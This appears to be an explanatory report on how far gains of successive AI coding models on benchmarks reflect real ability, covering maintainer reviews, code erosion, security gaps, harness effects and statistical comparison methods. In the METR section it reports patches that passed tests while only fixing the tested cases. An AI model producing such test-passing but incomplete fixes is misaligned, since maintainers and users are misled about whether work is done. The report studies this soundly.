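All six agents score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified. With tools, their averages on the esoteric languages range from 11% for Kimi K2.5 to nearly 100% for GPT-5.4. This is a strong reason to doubt that similar scores on familiar Python tasks mean similar ability elsewhere. But none of the six is the direct successor of another, so the study doesn't measure what a new generation adds. Brainfuck is also a poor substitute for a company's private language, which was presumably designed to be easy to use.

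### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

These projects differ a lot from benchmark tasks with automated tests, so practice on coding benchmarks can't easily explain a rise this large. But the projects also test skills other than coding. Many involve design, video or architecture, and an agent may fail because it can't see what is wrong with a picture. Fable 5.2 also improved from 44.8% to 73.4% on a test of reading charts, so better vision may explain part of its gain on these projects.

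### How long does a benchmark stay new?

DeepSWE was new in May 2026. By September, several leading models had nearly the same score on it, while other tests still separated them:

| | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | 16.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% | 38.8% |

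From Sol to Astra, the DeepSWE score rose by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error, while the Terminal-Bench score rose by more than 20 points. Judged by DeepSWE alone, OpenAI's new generation would seem no better at coding. LLM Reference lists DeepSWE scores of up to 79%, so models can still exceed 74%, but even a large improvement in a model now raises its score only slightly.

The bunching may be partly due to developers training their models for the format. Datacurve's main business is selling training data for coding, and Shi says the company helps AI developers track their models on DeepSWE. Nothing suggests that it sells the test tasks. But a developer that buys thousands of long tasks with short prompts and behavioural tests can use them to prepare a model well for DeepSWE, whoever wrote the tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes tasks that are new to a model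 from tasks that are also new to its developer, and in this case DeepSWE's tasks would be new only to the model.

Of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash seems the most likely to have mostly learned DeepSWE's format, since it scored 73.8% on that benchmark and the earlier Gemini 3 Flash scored 5%. Its Terminal-Bench result, far behind the other three models, fits that explanation. But on Real-SWE, whose code it can't have seen, it did almost as well as Astra and nearly twice as well as Sol. Real-SWE's prompts are about as brief as DeepSWE's, so the same training could have helped with both. If so, the model learned something useful for working in private code.

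Familiarity with the format can also come from the prompt. When OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode 1.1, it added instructions to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions, which are the kinds of things FrontierCode grades. OpenAI says these instructions are similar to some that Astra gets in its own coding tool, and that it didn't tune them for the test. But some of Astra's 5.8-point lead over Sol on that benchmark may come from instructions that would have helped Sol too.

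## What do reviewers find in code that passes its tests?

Nearly every score so far comes from automated tests. On a real project, a maintainer also reads a patch before merging it (accepting it into the main version) and may reject one that passes every test. If newer models understand codebases better, maintainers should be willing to merge more of the models' patches.

### METR's maintainer study

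In March 2026, METR published the most direct test of this. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, namely scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks, without being told who or what had written each one. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes and gave the main reason: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality.

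Reviewers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The published averages imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and the adjusted merge rate was about 33%. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it could easily be seven points too high or too low. But the gap would still be 20 points with a baseline of 61%, and 27 points with a baseline of 75%.

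Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that models can't write code maintainers would accept. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study shows how far a test score overstates the share of patches ready to merge without revision, and a model that responds well to review comments might close much of that gap.

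### What changed from one model to the next

These are the numbers of patches that passed the tests and went to the maintainers, and METR's estimates of each model's 50% time horizon. The estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
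| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. So part of the rise in the test score came from fixes that worked only on the cases the tests covered. Because 3.7 Sonnet got 70% more patches past the tests, the number of bad ones would have risen even if their share had stayed the same, so the higher number doesn't mean 3.7 Sonnet was more prone to such fixes.

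The merge rate barely changed from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed, but the maintainers rejected them for poor quality. By their judgement, the newer model was better at fixing bugs, though the study doesn't show whether it reasoned better or made fewer slips. The poor quality is also weak evidence against memorisation. If Opus 4 had been reproducing the human fixes from memory, its patches should have been about as acceptable as the human ones.

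Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Only three more of its patches passed the tests, so a benchmark would have shown almost no progress, but the maintainers saw a clear difference. Anthropic may have trained Sonnet 4.5 to write in a style that programmers like, or the model may have read the surrounding code more carefully. Only more careful reading would be better generalisation to an unfamiliar codebase.

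### Is progress slower by maintainers' standards?

METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If that were true of coding models in general, benchmarks would overstate progress as well as current ability.

The evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 20. That range doesn't account for the choice of models, which matters a great deal with only five. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the Claude models released around the same time, but its code quality was much worse. When METR kept only models that led the benchmark at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The result also varies by project, with merge rates rising more slowly than test scores on Sphinx and pytest but faster on scikit-learn.

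Without the adjustment for human patches, the difference is 15.5 points a year, and the statistical evidence for it is much stronger. But some of that difference is expected, because if maintainers accept only 68% of good human patches, a model's merge rate can't climb as steeply as a test score that can reach 100%.

The study ends with Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The nearest equivalent for 2026 models is FrontierCode, whose grading criteria come from maintainers. Claude Opus 4.8 led on the benchmark's hardest tasks in June with 13.4%, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). Those tasks are far harder than METR's, so the figure can't be used to extend METR's trend.

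### Code that has to be extended

Maintainers care about quality partly because someone will have to change the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such changes by making them extend their own code. It has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. Each problem starts with a small program, and later stages add requirements. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections, so an agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has a lot to rewrite.

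The agent is given the new requirements and its existing code, but no tests and no record of its earlier reasoning. No agent completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier stages, in 14.8% of stages.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of poor quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. They first give each function a weight:

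weight = C × √L

L is the number of lines in the function and C is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through it, which grows with every `if` and loop. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with C above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a weight of 200. Ten helper functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 3, have a combined weight of 120. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 200/320, or 0.63.

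In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last stage, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The model had replaced the library with its own code, which in simplified form looked like this:

```python
while i < len(args):
    if args[i] == "--data-dir":
        data_dir = args[i + 1]
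        i += 2
    elif args[i].startswith("--data-dir="):
        data_dir = args[i].split("=", 1)[1]
        i += 1
    # the same two branches again for each of six other options
```

The code works, but anyone who changes how the program reads options has to make the change in up to fourteen places.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The table compares successive models with 473 human-written Python projects. The second column counts the stages where each model passed all the tests for the new requirements.

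| | Stages passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Human projects | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's models wrote much cleaner code with each release, while the code from Anthropic's models stayed the same or got slightly worse. Later results on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard don't clearly continue either trend. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more stages than GPT-5.5, but its erosion went back up to 0.66. GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 0.16, below the human average, and an erosion of 0.56.

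Reasoning effort affects erosion about as much as several model releases do. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra-high. The models in the table ran at high effort, so later scores aren't strictly comparable with theirs.

It is also unclear how much erosion matters in practice. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a program's erosion and whether the agent passed the next stage, and only a weak one (0.17) with the cost of that stage. The number of lines of code predicted cost much better. Tangled code may still be harder for people to read, but it hadn't yet stopped the agents from extending their programs.

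### Is poor style a surface mistake?

Code with poor style can still build and do the right thing, so poor style is neither a surface mistake as defined here nor a logic error. But it raises the same question of whether the model made a careless slip or failed to work out how the codebase fits together.

Part of the problem is that models aren't asked for better code. In its standard prompt, *SlopCodeBench* tells the agent to satisfy the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." When Orlanski and colleagues listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. GPT-5.5 can therefore write well-organised code when asked. However, the same instruction reduced the share of stages at which it passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%.

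The instruction didn't stop the decline. Most models started with cleaner code but still let it deteriorate as the requirements grew. That looks more like a weakness in design, because keeping a growing program tidy means noticing when an early decision no longer fits and reworking it. Human projects deteriorate too, but less often and more slowly. (A stage adds a whole feature and a human commit may change a few lines, so the difference in speed is partly due to the size of the steps.)

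METR's "code quality" category includes both kinds of problem. A model that breaks a naming rule needs only a reminder, but duplicating a function the project already has suggests that the model never found it or didn't see that it applied. Giving agents the project's written conventions and repeating the review would help separate the two kinds.

### What static analysis finds

Static analysis tools look for likely problems in code without running it, so they are practical to use on thousands of programs. The best-known comparison of successive models comes from Sonar, a company that sells such a tool. SiliconANGLE's *Study finds newer LLMs introduce more severe coding bugs* (2025) reports that the proportion of bugs with the most severe rating was 93% higher for Claude Sonnet 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

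That proportion can rise just because the newer model makes fewer minor mistakes, as can happen when failures are sorted by type. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), the paper behind Sonar's figures, found no consistent trend towards shorter or simpler code in newer models, but it covered only five models.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench. Models that solved more problems generally made fewer definite coding errors, the category closest to surface mistakes. They also tended to write longer and more complex programs, with more warnings about style and structure.

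Longer programs contain more code for a tool to flag, and some of the differences shrank or reversed when Huang and colleagues counted warnings per line. On the simpler HumanEval tasks, better models more often wrote cleaner code. The study compares stronger and weaker models rather than successive versions, so it supports the view that definite errors decline with ability but doesn't show that newer models write worse code.

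The effect on real projects may depend more on how much code people accept than on which model wrote it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a study of GitHub projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but warnings and complexity also increased, and those increases lasted.

### Security across generations

Researchers have compared more model generations on security than on any other quality of code. *Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, compares four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on 119 short tasks. Each task involves a security risk that its description doesn't mention. One set of tests checks whether the program works, and another checks whether it withstands attacks. The security gap is the share of tasks with a working solution minus the share with a working and secure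 solution.

With ten attempts per task, the gap narrowed by about 22 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and by 13 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. Llama showed no clear change. These results are more encouraging than the title of the paper by Cannavale and colleagues, who call the progress of GPT and Claude marginal. They cite a figure of about 5 points, but that matches only the change from the first model to the second in each family.

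Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, repeated the comparison with 32 models and 100 attempts per task. These are the changes in the gap for a single attempt, in percentage points:

| Oldest model | Newest model | Change in security gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax M3 | −5.6 |
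| Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| GLM 4.5 | GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (could be chance) |

Gemini improved more than the table shows. Its share of working programs rose from 69% to 94%, while programs that worked but were insecure stayed at around 30% of all programs. The insecure share of working programs therefore fell from about 44% to 30%. As with logic errors, the rate among working programs is a better measure of the model than the rate among all attempts.

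Veracode (2025), a company that sells security testing, reported less progress. In October 2025, it found that GPT-5 passed 70% of its security checks, compared with 50% to 60% for most earlier models, while Claude Sonnet fell from 53% to 50% between versions 4 and 4.5. A three-point drop on only 80 tasks is weak evidence that Sonnet got worse. Veracode attributes GPT-5's gain to reasoning before answering, because a version without reasoning scored 52%. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Cannavale and colleagues turned it off in GPT-5.2 and still found a much smaller gap than in GPT-4 Turbo.

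Some weaknesses have hardly changed. Nearly every model writes a user's message straight into a log file, so a user can forge a log entry by including a line break. Models from seven companies leave out the one-line fix almost every time, which is too consistent to be random error. They seem to have learned the habit from public code.

Other weaknesses are new. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, for one kind of task, older models wrote code that searched for the user's text exactly as typed, while the newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated it as a regular expression, a pattern written in a small matching language. This is more flexible, but an attacker can write a pattern that keeps the program busy for a very long time. Newer GPT models also wrote code that read past the end of a block of memory in tasks that GPT-4o had handled safely. There are only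 about four tasks per weakness on average, so a large jump may reflect a new approach to one or two of them.

The clearest evidence about generalisation comes from comparing languages. One task is to check the digital signature on a login token, and a safe program must accept only the signing method it expects. Across all 32 models, 4% of the working Python programs got this wrong, compared with 73% in Go and 71% in C. The usual Python library requires the programmer to name the method before it will read a token, so almost every Python program was safe. In Go and C, where nothing required this, most programs left the check out. The models had learned to use the Python library correctly but didn't apply the principle behind it in other languages.

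## How can two generations be compared fairly?

Most of the comparisons of generations so far have had an avoidable weakness, such as different harnesses, a single run per task or missing results for the older model. A fairer experiment would go like this:

1. Take an older and a newer model from the same developer, and 100 tasks from a benchmark that both may have seen. Write a changed version of each task, and add 100 new tasks that postdate both models' training data.
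2. Run both models in the same harness, with the same tools, reasoning effort and budget, and repeat every task about five times.
3. Ask people who don't know which model wrote the code to sort the failures into code that doesn't run, code that runs but does the wrong thing, and unfinished work.
4. Compare the newer model's gains on the three sets of tasks, using a test and a scale chosen before anyone sees the results.

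If the newer model also does better on the changed and new tasks, comparing the two models' sorted failures shows whether it makes fewer surface mistakes or gets the logic right more often.

### One harness, and enough time

Developers' launch tables often combine results from different set-ups. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables released with four new models in one week of September. On AutomationBench, a benchmark for agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same models. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would put Sol ahead by 19.8 points.

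The harness alone can change a model's score by several points. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 80.4% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard one. The older Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in Claude Code, so Fable leads by 4.2 points when both models use that harness, but by 1.5 points if Fable's score comes from Terminus 2. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) cites an 18-point difference between harnesses on another benchmark, WildClawBench.

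*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found even larger effects from changing the harness on Terminal-Bench and traced them to time limits. Moving from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 20 points and GPT-5.4 mini's by about 30. When the researchers gave the models up to 32 times as long, most of GPT-5.4's gap closed and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank to 5 points. The models could do most of the tasks in either harness but were slower in Terminus 2.

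Time limits can affect a comparison between generations. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended when time ran out, and under a tight limit a newer model can score higher just by working faster. Running both models at several time limits separates speed from ability. If the older model solves the same tasks when given more time, the newer model's advantage on those tasks is speed, which is still useful.

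Reasoning effort is harder to hold fixed than time. The same "high" setting may make one generation write twice as much as another, so it helps to also record tokens or cost, and compare the models at the same number of tokens or the same cost.

Using the same harness for both models isn't perfectly neutral either, since a developer may have trained its newer model to work in the developer's own harness. Testing each model in both a standard harness and the developer's would show whether the newer model's gain depends on the harness.

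Some attempts fail before the model has done anything, because a connection drops or a test machine crashes. Buchanan and colleagues excluded such failures, roughly 27% of the original attempts, from their analysis of how attempts ended. The safest approach is to rerun these attempts, because counting them as failures would penalise whichever model happened to have more dropped connections and crashes.

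### What happens when the tasks are repaired

Both models should also be tested on the same version of the benchmark. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan and colleagues, who led the repair, ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Most scores rose, with the largest gain, 12.1 points, for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but the scores of the two weakest combinations fell. Someone who compared an older model's score on version 2.0 with a newer model's score on version 2.1 could therefore mistake the effect of the repair for an improvement between generations.

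Sixteen of the 28 tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. Another common fault, in 12 tasks, was that something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory or time. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

The 28 repairs together raised the average score by about four points, and a few of them made most of the difference. One task asks for a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the team changed only the tests. By Buchanan and colleagues' figures, five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in the repaired tasks' scores.

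Some repairs lowered scores. In a typesetting task, a faulty set-up had left the tests without a correct version to compare against, so wrong answers passed. After the team fixed this, the task's pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

The models ranked in almost the same order on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), although some combinations moved by up to three places. This is reassuring for broad rankings, but successive generations are often so close that a shift of three places or a few points can determine which ranks higher.

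Repairing faulty tests can also help detect memorisation. If a newer model's lead shrinks once a test accepts any correct solution, the lead may have depended on remembering what the faulty test required. On Terminal-Bench, leads grew by about 4% on average after the repairs, so there is no general sign of memorisation. But 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were rated hard, and weaker models had little to gain from fairer versions of hard tasks.

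Ideally, the people repairing a benchmark should not know which model failed a task. If they investigate only the newer model's failures, they will mostly find faults that hurt that model, and fixing those will exaggerate its lead. Terminal-Bench's team reduced this risk by using user reports and the records of 13 models.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers now use version numbers to show when old scores no longer apply. They went straight from 3.0 to 4.0 because the update removed tasks and changed the agents' resources, so every model had to be run again.

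### A comparison of 100 tasks

Here are invented pass rates for two models on 100 familiar tasks, changed versions of those tasks, and 100 new tasks. For simplicity, each model gets one attempt per task.

| | Familiar | Changed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| New model | 70% | 57% | 52% |
| Gain | 10 | 7 | 7 |

To judge whether the 10-point gain on the familiar tasks could be luck, we need each model's result on every task, not just the two scores. Suppose the new model solves 12 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 2 that the old one solved. Both models get the same result on the other 86 tasks, so those tasks don't help show which is better.

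McNemar's test uses only the 14 tasks on which the two models got different results. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would then happen about 1.3% of the time, so the gain is probably real.

The same scores could come from 25 newly solved tasks and 15 newly failed ones. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time, so the evidence for a real gain would be much weaker. Treating the scores as if the models had attempted different tasks would give about 14%, even for the 12-to-2 split. Comparing results task by task is therefore more sensitive when the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks.

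Suppose the new model solves 13 changed tasks that the old model failed, and fails 6 that the old model solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time. To judge whether the improvement is specific to the benchmark, we need to test whether the 10-point gain on familiar tasks differs from the 7-point gain on changed tasks. Finding that only the first gain is statistically significant doesn't show that the two differ.

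Two generations can be compared by putting a 95% interval around the change in the transfer gap, which has grown from 10 points to 13. A computer draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next. The sample includes all four results for each task drawn, one for each model on each version. The computer calculates the change in the gap for that sample and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the answers form the interval.

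The width of the interval depends on how often a change affects the two models differently. If the new model did relatively worse on the changed version of 11 tasks and relatively better on 8, the interval would run from about −6 to 12 points, so the new model may depend either more or less on familiar material than the old one. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would take about 800 tasks, far more than most agent benchmarks have.

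The sorted failures may be more informative. Suppose 14 of the old model's programs for the changed tasks don't run, compared with 4 of the new model's. Of the programs that run, 50 of the old model's 86 pass (58%), as do 57 of the new model's 96 (59%). Almost all of the gain that carried over to the changed tasks would then come from fewer surface mistakes, although the sample is again small.

Comparisons should use more than one run of each task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a new model, gives a Terminal-Bench score based on a single run of each task. With 89 tasks, chance can move such a score by about five points from one run to the next. The standard for the benchmark's own leaderboard is five runs. McNemar's test uses one pass or fail result per task, so researchers need a rule for combining the five results, such as counting a task as solved if at least three runs pass. Resampling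 can use each task's pass rate directly.

Running 100 tasks five times still gives only 100 separate tasks. If many tasks come from one project, as with Django in SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole projects is safer than resampling individual tasks.

### Points or odds?

Which model has the larger transfer gap can depend on the scale used to measure it, so a larger sample won't settle every disagreement. Suppose an old model's success rate falls from 50% to 40% when the tasks change, and a new model's falls from 90% to 84%. The new model loses fewer percentage points (6 rather than 10), but its failure rate rises by 60%, compared with 20% for the old model.

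| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 6 |
| Share of passes lost | 20% | 7% |
| Increase in failures | 20% | 60% |
| Drop in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The new model copes better with the changes by the first two measures and worse by the last two. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, ln(p / (1 − p)). They stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a drop from 90% to 84% counts for more than a drop from 50% to 44%.

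The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are better for estimating how many more tasks will fail in unfamiliar code, and log-odds are better for judging whether one model relies more on familiarity than another. In the simplest statistical model of test scores, making every task harder by the same amount lowers every AI model's log-odds of success equally. A larger drop for the new model would therefore suggest that something besides the added difficulty hurt its performance.

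However, log-odds are very sensitive to faulty tasks when scores are near the top of the scale. If 5 of the 100 tasks were broken and neither model could pass them, leaving them out would increase the old model's drop only from 0.41 to 0.42, but the new model's from 0.54 to 0.86.

Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one supports their view. It also helps to use tasks hard enough that the newer model fails many of them, because percentage points and log-odds usually give similar results when pass rates are between about 30% and 70%.

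### Giving both models the same training

Even a well-run comparison can't show whether a newer model is better in general or has just been trained more on tasks of that type. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) separates the two by giving older and newer models the same task-specific training before testing them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split 56 base models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This material was not supposed to contain the test questions.

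After that practice, the newer models' lead disappeared. The differences were −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, but the GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a small lead could remain there. The older models improved a great deal from the practice and the newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already practised.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models had learned the format of the test more than its answers. On two other benchmarks, where models normally choose the most likely ending for a question, the newer models scored no higher than the older ones. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with answers labelled A to D, the newer models scored higher. If they had memorised the answers, that should have helped them in both formats.

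Newer models may still have been better than older ones, because the comparison holds computing power fixed and developers were also using more of it. The newer models' lead also shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice material was a poor match, since MMLU Pro offers ten answers per question and most of their material offered four. When they cut the test to four answers per question, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and could have been due to chance.

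Giving models the same training before testing them also cancels out the advantage of earlier practice, even though that practice may have made a newer model better for its users. The comparison shows which model would do best after equal training, but not which is more useful as released.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), a larger follow-up, applied equal training to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before this training and about 88% afterwards (converted from rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76). Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to reflect how well each model had been prepared for each benchmark.

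None of these tests involved writing code. The nearest experiment that did is JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026), which uses Django because it makes up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers built three kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function, finishing a partly written one, and repairing a broken one. Each kind had 3,180 training examples and 359 test tasks. The researchers trained several models on one kind at a time. Every model improved at that kind, but the gains carried over weakly or not at all to the other two kinds or to LiveCodeBench.

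JetBrains also tested public models that other developers had trained specifically for SWE-bench. These had improved greatly on SWE-bench, but on the Django tasks and LiveCodeBench they got worse more often than better. Only DeepSWE-Preview, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, improved more often than it declined.

These results show that a large gain on SWE-bench can fail to carry over even within the same codebase, but they probably exaggerate the problem for agents. According to the accompanying paper, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), the models worked without an agent harness, so a model trained to search files and run tests couldn't do either. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose training covers many kinds of task at once.

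JetBrains measured how training a model on one task affects its performance on others. It didn't test whether an older model catches up with a newer one after the same training. Researchers could test this by training two successive open models of the same size on all three training sets, then comparing the models on the Django tests and on another project. Outsiders usually can't run this experiment on the newest Claude and GPT models because they can't train them.

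### Scores that other benchmarks don't predict

A model that has practised for one benchmark should do better on it than its other results suggest. To look for such scores, researchers need a way to predict a result on one benchmark from results on the rest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a single number for its capability and every benchmark a number for its difficulty:

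predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C and D are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores rise with capability on that benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, this method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index.

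Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2.3 should score 65%, and its successor, at 2.5, should score 73%. If the successor scores 85% instead, 12 points are unexplained.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on tasks that combine text and images.

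A high score on SWE-bench Verified could therefore come from practice on that benchmark or from being good at coding generally. Results on other coding benchmarks can show which. If the newer model's scores on private code and new tasks are also higher than its estimated capability predicts, it has become better at coding. If only its SWE-bench Verified score is higher than predicted, the gain is more likely to be specific to that benchmark. The capability estimate should exclude SWE-bench Verified, because an inflated score there would also raise the predicted score it is compared with.

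Differences in set-up can also affect comparisons between generations. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's capability at 2.22 and Claude Opus 4's at 2.26, which by their conversion means Opus 4 could handle tasks about 16% longer. METR estimates the models' time horizons at 1.0 and 1.7 hours, which suggests a much larger improvement. The results may differ because Opus 4 improved mainly at software, but METR's margins of error are wide. Ho and colleagues' figures are also for 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens and Opus 4 with 16,000, so they don't compare the models at equal effort.

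A single number fitted to many benchmark scores may not measure general ability, because developers tend to train for the same popular tests. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models led on both MMLU and GSM8K because they had been trained for both. A number fitted to those two scores would have counted this test preparation as higher capability, and comparing the scores with each other would not have revealed the problem.

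The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence that the common factor isn't mostly shared preparation. A single factor explained 70% of the differences in scores before the models received equal training and 86% afterwards. If the factor had mostly reflected shared preparation, equalising that preparation should have weakened it. The factor also tracked the computing power used to train the models. But the models were small and the tests were mostly multiple-choice, so it isn't clear that the same would be true of coding agents.

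### What a leaderboard would have to publish

Outsiders could do much of this checking if developers and benchmark maintainers published more than a score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would report what reviewers found and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a separate score for that part.

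The second score would be especially useful for comparing generations. OpenAI found 82 seriously flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but Ganhotra notes that it didn't publish a label for each task. Outsiders can therefore only put limits on how much of the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 came from those tasks. With the labels and both models' results on every task, they could work out the exact amount in minutes and also run McNemar's test.

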